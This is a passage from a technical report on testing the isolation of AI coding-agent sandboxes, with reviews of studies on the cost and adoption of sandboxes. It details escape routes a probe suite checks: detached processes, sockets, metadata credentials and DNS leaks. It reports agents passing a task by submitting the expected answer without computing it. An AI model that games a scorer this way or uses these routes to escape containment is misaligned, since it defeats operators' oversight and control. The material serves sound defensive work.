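| Network, direct | Listeners on local and private addresses | The worker cannot reach them or the cloud-metadata address | The listeners' logs; firewall counters |
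| Network, direct | An unlisted host, if the worker has a web proxy | The proxy refuses the request | The proxy's log |
| Broker, enablement | The test vendor and a valid test token | A permitted request returns an answer | The canary key in the test vendor's log |
| Broker, direct | An invalid token, and another worker's token | The broker refuses both | The broker's log; no request at the test vendor |
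| Broker, direct | A foreign credential in each login header | The test vendor receives only the canary key | The headers that the test vendor received |
| Broker, direct | An unapproved endpoint, model and destination | The broker refuses each one | The broker's log; no request at the test vendor |
| Broker, adversarial | A tiny budget and ten requests sent at once | The total cost stays within the cap | The broker's accounts and the test vendor's count |
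| Canary key, direct | A test vendor that repeats the key in its replies | The worker's environment, files, logs and responses do not contain the key | The search results; a planted copy that the search finds |

### Files and processes

Each canary file needs its own random value, so that a leaked value shows which file it came from. The value should also have the same format as the secret it represents. In Claude Code, a user can write a pattern that marks the secret part of a file, and sandboxed commands on Linux then see a placeholder instead of the secret. Anthropic warns that by default, if the pattern matches nothing, commands can read the real file. A realistic canary would expose a faulty pattern before the file contained a real token.

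Boundary-Bench leaves every file readable because its restrictions are meant to prevent tampering. Its file probes therefore do not test whether a worker can read secret files, and a supervisor that reused them unchanged could approve a worker that can read the broker's credential.

Probes that test writes should also cover protected files that do not exist yet. According to OpenAI, Codex with bubblewrap blocks the first missing part of a protected path so that a command cannot create it. A supervisor that relies on this should run a probe that tries to create `.codex/config.toml` in a project without a `.codex` folder.

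Docker Sandboxes also needs a canary in the shared skills folder. Docker shares this folder between the host and supported agents unless the agent has opted out, even if the sandbox has no project folder from the host. The operator should check whether one worker can leave instructions there for another.

Process numbers can mislead a probe. If the worker has its own process list, process 4312 on the host may not exist inside the sandbox, or that number may belong to one of the worker's own processes. After the probe tries to stop the marker process, the supervisor should therefore check that the marker is still running. For a process that must keep running, such as the broker, the probe can use signal zero, which makes the kernel check permission without delivering a signal.

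The relay that carries requests to the broker may run inside the sandbox, where the worker can see it. OpenAI changed Codex to make it harder for sandboxed code to read or alter the memory of its relay processes. A probe should confirm that the worker can send data through the relay but cannot inspect the relay itself.

Whether becoming administrator counts as a test failure depends on the isolation boundary. Docker lets the agent use `sudo` inside its microVM, so it isn't a failure there. With any virtual machine, the supervisor should run the file and network probes a second time as the guest's administrator. The SharedRoot flaw in Claude Cowork exposed the Mac's files only to the guest's administrator, so probes run as an ordinary user would have missed it.

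A child process can also keep running after its worker stops, because inherited restrictions such as Landlock's do not terminate it. Varlock warns that a process can detach from its parent and so escape a guard that watches only the agent's process tree. To test for this, the probe starts a detached child, then the supervisor stops the whole worker and checks the host for any of its processes that are still running. The test destroys the sandbox, so it should run in a second sandbox with the same settings.

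### Sockets, keychains and shared memory

According to Varlock, a rule against reading a folder does not stop a process from connecting to a socket in it. Each IPC probe therefore has to attempt a connection. On a host that runs Docker, the probe can test the Docker socket with a harmless request for the version. On a host without Docker, the connection would fail even if the sandbox allowed it, so the supervisor puts a listener at the socket's usual path. For the SSH agent, the supervisor can load a disposable key and check that the worker can neither list nor use it.

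A password manager needs the same kind of probe as the system keychain. Varlock's macOS sandbox blocks 1Password's helper program because an agent could otherwise use the session the user has already unlocked. The supervisor should run the probe while a test vault is unlocked, because the request would fail on a locked vault even without the sandbox.

Desktop services can start programs outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that on macOS, sandboxed commands can launch other applications without restrictions if the user allows Apple Events, the messages that programs use to control each other. On WSL2, a command can start a Windows program through a Unix socket unless the user has installed the optional seccomp filter. A supervisor on WSL2 should try to start a harmless Windows program from inside the sandbox.

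Each worker should have a private, working `/dev/shm` that does not contain the supervisor's canary object. The suite must not require all shared memory to fail, because Python's standard locks between processes need `/dev/shm` on Linux and blocking it would break some projects' tests.

To test for inherited files, the supervisor opens a canary file and then launches the sandbox through its normal start-up code. The worker should have only its expected input and output connections. A separate test is needed because the read probes would not reveal a file left open at launch.

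### DNS lookups

A DNS probe looks up a name that nobody has used before, such as `w17-8f3c2a.probe.example`, in a zone whose server the tester controls. If the lookup leaves the sandbox, the resolver has to contact that server, and the name appears in the server's log. The name must be new each time because a resolver could answer a repeated lookup from its cache.

A name-resolution error inside the worker doesn't prove that the name stayed on the machine, because a firewall may have blocked only the answer. It also doesn't prove that the destination is missing from the allowlist. Anthropic notes that a program that ignores the proxy settings may report this error for an allowlisted destination because it has no direct network route.

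The supervisor also looks up a second unique name from the host. If that name does not appear in the log, the log or the zone is not working and the result is inconclusive. The supervisor should wait long enough for retries, perhaps a minute, before it counts the absence of the first name as a pass.

Tests should cover several alternative routes for DNS lookups. The worker can send a lookup directly to a public resolver over UDP or TCP. On many Linux systems, a local service also performs lookups for programs that connect to its Unix socket. A web proxy can leak a hostname if it looks up the host before checking the allowlist, because the name reaches the outside server even though the proxy then refuses the connection.

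### Network routes

UDP is connectionless, so a program can send a packet and get no error even if it is blocked. Only the test server's log can show whether the packet arrived. The log also helps with TCP, because a timeout inside the worker could mean that a firewall blocked either the request or only the reply.

IPv6 needs its own probes because a firewall may have separate rules for it. If the host has no IPv6 connection, the probe fails whether or not the sandbox blocks IPv6. The supervisor can mark the probe as not applicable only after a control connection from the host also fails, and must test again if the host later gets IPv6.

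An older edition of Docker's documentation lists four address ranges that Docker Sandboxes blocked by default: `10.0.0.0/8`, `172.16.0.0/12`, `192.168.0.0/16` and `127.0.0.0/8`. The first three are for private networks and the last is for local services. A suite can test an address in each range, along with the host's address on the sandbox's network. It should also test `169.254.169.254`, where many cloud machines can obtain credentials for their cloud account. This probe should record only whether it connected, to avoid copying a real credential into the test report.

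Local addresses need testing by hostname as well as by IP address. Claude Code's proxy refuses allowed hostnames that resolve only to local addresses, but Anthropic says this check does not cover requests for a numeric IP address. If the worker has a web proxy, the tester can temporarily allow a test hostname that resolves to a local listener and confirm that the proxy still refuses it.

A cloud sandbox may also expose its provider's management service. Davidovich and colleagues added a firewall rule to block the ports used to control their sandboxes, because an agent could have used them to gain more access. Operators of rented sandboxes should ask their provider about such ports and test them.

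The firewall scripts mentioned earlier reject forbidden connections immediately instead of silently discarding them, which makes the suite faster. With a five-second timeout, 24 discarded connections would take two minutes if the suite tried them one at a time.

### The broker and the canary key

For these probes, the broker runs its normal code but sends requests to the test vendor with the canary key. The supervisor first confirms that the test vendor received the key, because a broker that never adds a credential would pass every search for a leak.

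The test vendor then returns the key wherever a faulty service might leak it, such as in an error message, a header, a redirect or a streamed answer that splits the key between two pieces. The supervisor should search the worker's environment, files and logs, and everything the broker returned, for the key in plain text and common encodings. It should also search the broker's logs, which should not contain the key either.

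A separate search for the real credential must run outside the worker, because a probe inside the sandbox would need a copy of the key to search for it. The supervisor can copy the worker's files out and search the copies. This cannot rule out that the key was briefly in the worker's memory, but the canary tests cover some of the ways it could get there.

The enablement probe should follow the same route as the harness. Docker says its sandboxes can use either of two proxies, depending on how the program is configured, and only one adds credentials. A probe could therefore succeed through that proxy while the harness sent its placeholder through the other. After the canary tests, one cheap request to the real vendor confirms that the production settings work.

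### Four workers and 12 ordered pairs

Worker 1 may be able to read worker 2's files even if worker 2 cannot read worker 1's, so each ordered pair of workers needs its own test. With n workers there are n × (n − 1) ordered pairs, so four workers have 4 × 3 = 12.

Suppose the supervisor creates four sandboxes and runs the suite before starting any harness. Each sandbox contains a canary file, a marker process, a shared-memory object and a network listener, and has its own broker socket and token. The worker in each sandbox runs six probes against each of the other three sandboxes. It tries to read the other sandbox's file, signal its process, open its shared memory, contact its listener, connect to its broker socket, and use its token through the worker's own socket. This gives 72 results, six for each of the 12 ordered pairs. The table shows invented results for the file probe.

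| Worker running the probe | Canary 1 | Canary 2 | Canary 3 | Canary 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Own file | Readable | Refused | Refused |
| Worker 2 | Refused | Own file | Refused | Refused |
| Worker 3 | Refused | Readable | Own file | Refused |
| Worker 4 | Readable | Readable | Readable | Own file |

Five of the 12 tests fail, probably because of only two faults. Worker 4 can read every canary, which suggests that its sandbox includes the parent folder `/srv/workers` instead of only `/srv/workers/4`. Every worker can read canary 2, so the supervisor may have put worker 2's home inside a shared folder, such as a package cache.

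If the supervisor tested each pair in only one direction, from the lower-numbered worker to the higher, it would run six tests. It would find worker 2's exposed home directory, because worker 1 can read it, but would miss the fault in worker 4's sandbox, because worker 4 would never run a probe.

A fifth worker adds eight pairs, and 20 workers have 380, which means 2,280 results at six probes per pair. When a new worker is tested against a running one, untrusted code in the old worker could also interfere with the probe there. It takes fewer tests to keep one permanent sandbox, with canaries and no harness, and test each new worker against it in both directions. That would catch worker 4's oversized mount if the permanent sandbox's files are under the same parent folder. It might miss a fault that affects only two particular workers, so the supervisor still needs to test every pair whenever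 it changes how it builds sandboxes.

### When to run the suite again

Every new sandbox needs the file, process, IPC, DNS and network probes, as well as a short broker test. The full suite, with the twin and all the pairs, should run after a change to the kernel, hypervisor, harness, sandbox tool, broker, disk image, mounts or network rules. The kernel is included partly because it determines which Landlock rules are available.

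Harness updates can change what the sandbox blocks even if the operator's settings stay the same. Anthropic says that before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to any address an allowed hostname resolved to. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn unsandboxed retries back on after the user had forbidden them. Both updates made the sandbox stricter, but a later one could loosen it.

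A restart can also remove a protection, as the lost ICMP block in Docker Sandboxes showed. Open Security Architecture's guidance on SI-6 lists startup, restart, shutdown and abort as points when an organisation may need to verify its security functions. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires checks at startup or restart, on command and at least monthly, according to Cloudaware's *SI-6 Security and Privacy Function Verification (M)(H)*. A month is a reasonable maximum interval between runs of the full suite on a host that seems unchanged.

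The supervisor should not rely on probes inside a worker whose harness has already run, because the worker could falsify the results. If the host restarts or its network rules change, it is safer to stop the worker and continue the task in a new sandbox. The supervisor can also inspect firewall rules and mounts from the host without the worker's cooperation.

### What a pass leaves unproved

Passing these tests cannot rule out an unknown flaw in the kernel, the hypervisor or gVisor. The probes attempt ordinary forbidden actions and a few simple workarounds, none of which an attacker with a new kernel flaw would need.

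Passing these tests also does not show that data stays inside. The worker can still put source code in a model request, and the broker's enablement probe confirms that this channel works. A web proxy can pass the unlisted-host probe and still permit domain fronting, because the probe sends an ordinary request that states its true destination.

Untested paths are the hardest limitation to judge. Rabin and colleagues acknowledge that their 51 scenarios do not cover every kind of malicious activity. Davidovich and colleagues say that they measured how much their restrictions reduced performance, not how well they improved security. Zhao reports no successful attacks in 80 tests of Aegis OS with all components on. If those tests were a random sample of independent attacks, the true success rate would be below 4 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But Zhao designed the tests around known components,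 and a real attacker would look for weaknesses elsewhere.

An inventory can reveal some of these paths. Before the harness starts, the supervisor lists every mount, socket, open file, environment variable name and network interface visible in the sandbox, then compares them with a list that a person has approved. It stops the run if it finds any unexpected item, even one that no probe covers. This would catch a newly shared folder or a forwarded socket after an update, but not a new function in a service that the worker already has permission to use.

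## Experiments and surveys on the cost and use of isolation

A sandbox that passes every probe can still be hard to work in. An agent that cannot install a compiler may fail its task or spend more money finding another way, and a developer who finds the sandbox awkward may stop using it. Several studies from 2026 measured these effects, and one also asked developers whether they use a sandbox.

### Coding tasks under tighter policies

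Davidovich and colleagues used Boundary-Bench to run 12 model-harness pairs on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public collection of command-line jobs such as compiling a program or repairing a git repository. Each pair attempted each task three times under each of three policies, for a total of 9,612 trials.

- Under the open policy, the agent runs as root, the Linux administrator account, with full network access and writable files.
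- The non-root policy removes administrator rights and leaves files and network open.
- The strict policy, which draws on the US government's catalogue of security controls, also limits the network to 205 listed domains and the vendor's own address. It makes most of the file system read-only and closes the remaining routes to administrator rights.

The agents got no warning of the restrictions and met them only as ordinary errors.

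| Model | Harness | Success, open | Success, non-root | Success, strict | Cost change, open to strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | +23% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | +33% |
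| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | +19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | +35% |
| Kimi K3 | Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | +47% |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminus-2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | +31% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Terminus-2 | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | +34% |
| MiniMax M3 | Terminus-2 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | +36% |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167% |

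Under the strict policy, every pair's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its mean cost per task rose, by 16.0 to 167.3 per cent. Grok 4.5 lost the least success but had by far the largest increase in cost. One pass through the tasks cost about the same with Grok 4.5 as with GPT-5.6 Sol under the open policy, but 123 dollars against Sol's 59 under the strict policy, for nearly the same success rate. Public rankings come from unrestricted runs, so an operator who uses one to pick a model could pick badly.

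Small differences in the table mean little with three trials per task. Four pairs did slightly better under the strict policy than under the non-root one, probably by chance.

The harness can affect an agent's success more than the policy does. When Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna in Grok Build instead of Codex, its success rate under the open policy fell from 71.9 to 34.5 per cent, about twice the drop that the strict policy caused. A supervisor therefore has good reason to run each vendor's model in that vendor's harness.

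### Seven impossible tasks

Some tasks are impossible for any agent under the strict policy. To find them, the researchers replayed each task's reference solution under that policy, and it still worked for 50 tasks. For another 32, they wrote a new solution that complied with the policy. The remaining seven had no permitted solution.

Six of the seven tasks require the agent to write in a protected directory, for example to install a program in `/usr/local/bin` or put logs in `/var`. The last needs a file from Hugging Face, which is not on the allowlist. Agents still passed it in 13 trials by submitting the exact expected number, which was all the scoring script checked. In the trial the researchers describe, the download had failed and the agent had computed nothing. The model may have memorised the answer, but the researchers could not establish this.

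Without the seven tasks, the losses shrink to between 2.4 and 13.5 points. Some scoring scripts were also too narrow. One checked for a new copy of the database program SQLite only where an administrator would have installed it. After the researchers corrected that script, success on the task under the strict policy rose from zero to 80.6 per cent. The figures in the table predate these corrections, so they slightly overstate the losses.

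### Where the losses came from

On the 82 solvable tasks, the average success rate fell from 72.5 per cent under the open policy to 66.9 per cent without root, and to 65.1 per cent under the strict policy. About three quarters of the loss therefore occurred when root was removed, before the file and network limits were added.

The order in which the restrictions were added exaggerates the effect of removing root access. If a task's usual solution installs a package system-wide, either the lack of root or a read-only system folder is enough to stop it, but the failure is attributed entirely to the non-root policy because that policy came first. Of the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, 15 conflicted with only the file and privilege limits, 11 with those and the network limit, and six with only the network limit.

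The extra cost was less concentrated in the first step. On those 32 tasks, the average cost without root was 1.75 times the cost under the open policy, and under the strict policy it was 2.59 times. On the 50 tasks whose reference solutions still worked, cost rose by less than a fifth and success barely changed. An operator can use the same method cheaply by running a project's build and tests in the sandbox with a script to find what is missing before paying for an agent.

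A microVM might avoid much of the loss, because the worker can have administrator rights inside it without having them on the host. Docker allows this arrangement, but Boundary-Bench did not test it, and the SharedRoot flaw in Claude Cowork shows that it is safe only if the host shares very little with the virtual machine.

### Timeouts and workarounds

The restrictions rarely made agents give up. On the 82 solvable tasks, agents stopped early in 2.4 per cent of runs under the open policy and 2.7 per cent under the strict one. Timeouts rose from 12.0 to 16.4 per cent and wrong solutions from 12.8 to 15.5 per cent. The four models in Terminus-2 accounted for most of the extra timeouts, while the extra failures in Codex were almost all wrong solutions. Longer time limits might therefore help some pairs but not others.

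One task required the statistics language R and an add-on package. In 31 of its 36 trials under the strict policy, the proxy refused requests to the usual package site. The agents tried other sites until they found the package in a permitted Ubuntu repository, and nearly all computed the right averages. All 36 trials still failed because each agent had installed the package where only its own script could load it.

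Workarounds raise costs even when they succeed. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex on two tasks, 100 times per task under each of the open and strict policies. Under the strict policy, success on a compiler-building task stayed at about 84 per cent, but the median cost rose 2.9 times. On an image-recognition task, success fell from 90 to 29 per cent and the cost tripled. The researchers read all 200 strict-policy runs and attributed 97 per cent of the change to agents abandoning a blocked route and building a substitute, often by compiling tools from source.

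Agents also retry after a refusal. Among 2,051 strict-policy trials with complete records, 675 included at least one refused action, and network refusals made up 90.5 per cent of all refusals. Trials that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refusals each, and one reached 171. Package installers retry automatically, so these counts do not show intent, and a supervisor that treats every refused connection as an attack would stop many honest agents. Telling the agent in advance which sites and folders it may use could reduce the number of refusals, but these trials did not test that.

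### What Boundary-Bench leaves out

Boundary-Bench covers one benchmark and one effort setting. It does not measure security, so two policies that each lost 15 points of success would look the same even if one stopped every attack and the other stopped none. Vendors' safety filters also ended 73 trials, although they did not intervene more often under the strict policy than under the open one.

All four authors work for Accomplish AI, which paid for the evaluation and also published the SharedRoot flaw. The company benefits from attention to agent security, but it is hard to tell which result would have helped it most. The company has released the code, so others can repeat the test.

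### Sandlock and the cost of a shared-kernel sandbox

The restrictions reduce how much work agents get done, but the mechanisms that enforce them can be very fast. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a shared-kernel sandbox for the short commands that agents run many times a minute. It enforces fixed rules, such as which folders a command may read, with Landlock and a seccomp filter. When a decision depends on what the program does, such as which address it contacts, the kernel pauses the system call while a helper process outside the sandbox decides whether to allow it.

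Sandlock needs no administrator rights or disk image. It fails to start on a kernel without Landlock version 6 rather than running with weaker restrictions and no warning. It can also hold a command's file changes until the caller accepts or discards them, and give each stage of a job different permissions.

Wang and Zheng measured its speed on one modest workstation with 8 GB of memory. The table includes Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory.

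| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running `echo`, start to finish | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times Sandlock's |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
| Redis response time that 99% of requests beat | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | About three times as long |
| Round trip of a small message, with Sandlock's helper checking each one | 0.020 ms | 0.055 ms | 0.019 ms |

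How much Docker's slower startup matters depends on how often containers are started. At these speeds, starting a separate container for each of 500 commands would take about 132 seconds in total, compared with three seconds in Sandlock. A supervisor that starts one container per worker adds only a quarter of a second per worker. Docker did poorly on the Redis test but matched the unsandboxed speed in the last row, so the way the benchmark connected to the container may explain part of the Redis gap.

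Redis performance is a poor guide to the performance of a build that opens thousands of small files. The Redis test also used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so it did not measure the overhead of holding file changes aside, which involves the helper in many file operations. All ten of Wang and Zheng's checks on permitted and forbidden actions gave the expected result, but they chose the checks themselves, and Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, the company behind Sandlock.

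The larger problem for a supervisor is that Sandlock's design assumes the harness is trustworthy. It also excludes kernel flaws from its threat model. A supervisor could wrap the whole harness in Sandlock, but Wang and Zheng didn't design it for that. They recommend a microVM for hostile code from several customers.

### Overheads of other sandboxes and brokers

*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) reports that a Seatbelt profile on macOS added 4.0 milliseconds to `echo` and 5.1 milliseconds to `git status`. This overhead is close to Sandlock's figure on Linux, although the machines and baselines differ.

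gVisor costs more for file access. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare agents, reports 2 to 5 milliseconds extra to open a network connection and 20 to 40 per cent extra for reading files in sequence. It calls the connection delay negligible because model replies take 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, and it dismisses the file overhead because file operations do not hold up those replies. That may be fair for an agent that mostly talks to services. A coding worker also compiles programs and runs test suites, so its operator should time a real build under gVisor before deciding.

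Preparing a sandbox's contents can take longer than starting it. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) trace slow start-up to the packages and data each script needs. Their system replaces one large image with a set of small saved states, each covering some of the likely requirements. Compared with existing methods using the same storage, this cut start-up delay by a factor of 3 to 22 and total running time by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3. A supervisor that works on a few known projects can get a similar benefit by preparing an image for each.

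Measurements of brokers for model requests are scarcer, but brokers for other purposes give a rough guide. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measured 28.2 milliseconds of added delay for changes to Kubernetes clusters and 136.9 milliseconds for changes to AWS network rules. That broker verifies certificates, creates a narrow credential and writes to a database for each request, so a broker for model requests should be faster. Even at 137 milliseconds each, 40 model requests would add about five and a half seconds to a session. *CapSeal* (2026) timed web and SSH requests and found that direct requests were faster than any of those sent through a service that holds the secret.

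Capacity could matter more than delay. The file-access broker in *Names Are Not Objects* completed about 200 small reads per second for one client but only about 300 in total for up to 16 clients, because it handled one request at a time. Twenty workers send model requests far more slowly than that, but a model broker that handled one request at a time would make the other 19 workers wait while it finished the longest answer.

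### SideKernel

A sandbox's speed matters little if developers do not use it. Prasakis (2026) built *SideKernel*, a microVM for macOS, to address that problem. Typing `sclaude` instead of `claude` starts Claude Code in a fresh virtual machine with the current folder attached. A small proxy on the Mac holds the user's Claude login and adds it to outgoing requests. The login enters the virtual machine only if the user first signs in there, in which case SideKernel moves it to the Mac's keychain and deletes the copy in the virtual machine.

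Many of SideKernel's conveniences weaken the boundary, as Prasakis acknowledges. The agent can change anything in the attached folder, and SideKernel automatically opens the agent's network ports on the Mac. It also copies the user's skills, plugins and agent definitions into the virtual machine, so the agent doesn't start with a clean home directory. These may be fair choices for a developer at the keyboard, but a supervisor should turn them off or use another tool.

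Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes on 23 tests of features such as file sharing, port access and saved settings. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, while Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru each passed 12. A sandbox passed a test if it had a built-in way to do the job, however awkward, and every test counted equally. Prasakis created SideKernel, wrote the tests and scored the results. The tests cover convenience, not resistance to attack, and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security. The paper includes no measurements of SideKernel's speed.

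### How many developers use a sandbox

Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2 per cent) ran their agents in an isolated environment, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 had never done so.

The 68 respondents came from Prasakis's professional network, a startup community in Zurich, and Georgia Tech's course forum and Slack channels. A third worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis expects the true share among developers to be considerably lower. Even with a random sample of this size, the share could plausibly lie anywhere from roughly 28 to 50 per cent. Prasakis treats the results as anecdotal and notes that the ready-made answers may have influenced people's responses.

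The survey may also undercount isolation. Seven of the 35 respondents who reported never using an isolated environment said their agent's built-in sandbox was enough. Some of them may well have been running commands in a sandbox, since Codex normally uses one. The survey is therefore better evidence about separate sandboxing tools than about confinement in general.

Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 said they had never considered it, 11 knew of no good option, and only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. This suggests that awkward tools are not the main obstacle. Awkwardness mattered more to the 33 current and former users. Eight of them disliked setting everything up from scratch, eight had trouble with networking, and seven had trouble sharing files, while only four complained of slowness. A supervisor removes most of these chores by scripting the setup of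 every home directory and network connection.

### Fewer permission prompts

Anthropic gives a different reason to use a sandbox: it interrupts the developer less. In October 2025 the company reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in its internal use of Claude Code, but it did not publish the number of users, the period or the method.

The reduction is plausible, since Claude Code can run a sandboxed command without asking, but it measures convenience. It would count as a safety gain only if the sandbox stopped the harmful commands that a person would have refused, or if people read the remaining prompts more carefully, and Anthropic reported neither. The figure has little direct relevance to an unattended worker, because nobody is there to answer prompts.

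### How well the boundaries hold

Controlled measurements of security are harder to find than measurements of speed. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) reports that frontier models reliably escape containers with common configuration weaknesses, so the security of a shared-kernel sandbox depends heavily on careful setup.

Tests of credential handling are more encouraging but small. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a vault outside the sandbox added a GitHub credential to requests. All 16 probes gave the expected result. The sandbox's 20 environment variables and 12 likely file locations held no secret, and GitHub still recognised the caller, so the vault was supplying the credential.

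Most tests of isolation methods use attacks chosen by the methods' designers. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that every paper proposing isolation or access control tested its method this way. None of the five isolation papers and six access-control papers compared its method with one from the other group on a shared benchmark. Rashidi also cites a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, which found that 69.0 to 98.6 per cent were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Relying on such a list instead of a sandbox is probably less safe than it appears.

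### The missing test of the whole design

Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock's overhead at a few milliseconds, using programs that had everything they needed. In Boundary-Bench, Davidovich and colleagues observed agents working without things they expected to have, and found that costs more than doubled for one model. This difference in setup can explain the different results. The extra cost comes from the policy's restrictions, so a faster sandbox would not help an agent that spends an hour compiling a tool it could not install.

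Wang and Zheng consider containers and microVMs too slow to start for short commands, but few of Prasakis's respondents complained about speed. The slower start hardly matters for a supervisor that starts one sandbox per worker.

None of these studies tests several vendors' harnesses, clean home directories and a model-egress broker together.

| System | Harnesses tested | Home directory | Model credential |
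|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary-Bench | Claude Code, Codex, Grok Build and Terminus-2 | All files stay readable | No broker; the harness contacts the model service itself |
| Sandlock | None; ordinary programs and small checks | Can hide the user's files | No broker |
| SideKernel | Claude Code | New system, with some of the user's settings copied in | Proxy on the host |

Results for separate parts of a design cannot simply be added together, because the parts can affect each other. In one Boundary-Bench task, the reference solution for repairing a git repository failed under the strict policy because it could not save a name and email address in root's git settings. A clean home directory also lacks those settings unless the supervisor writes them, so an agent could waste time on the same problem even when the rest of the design works.
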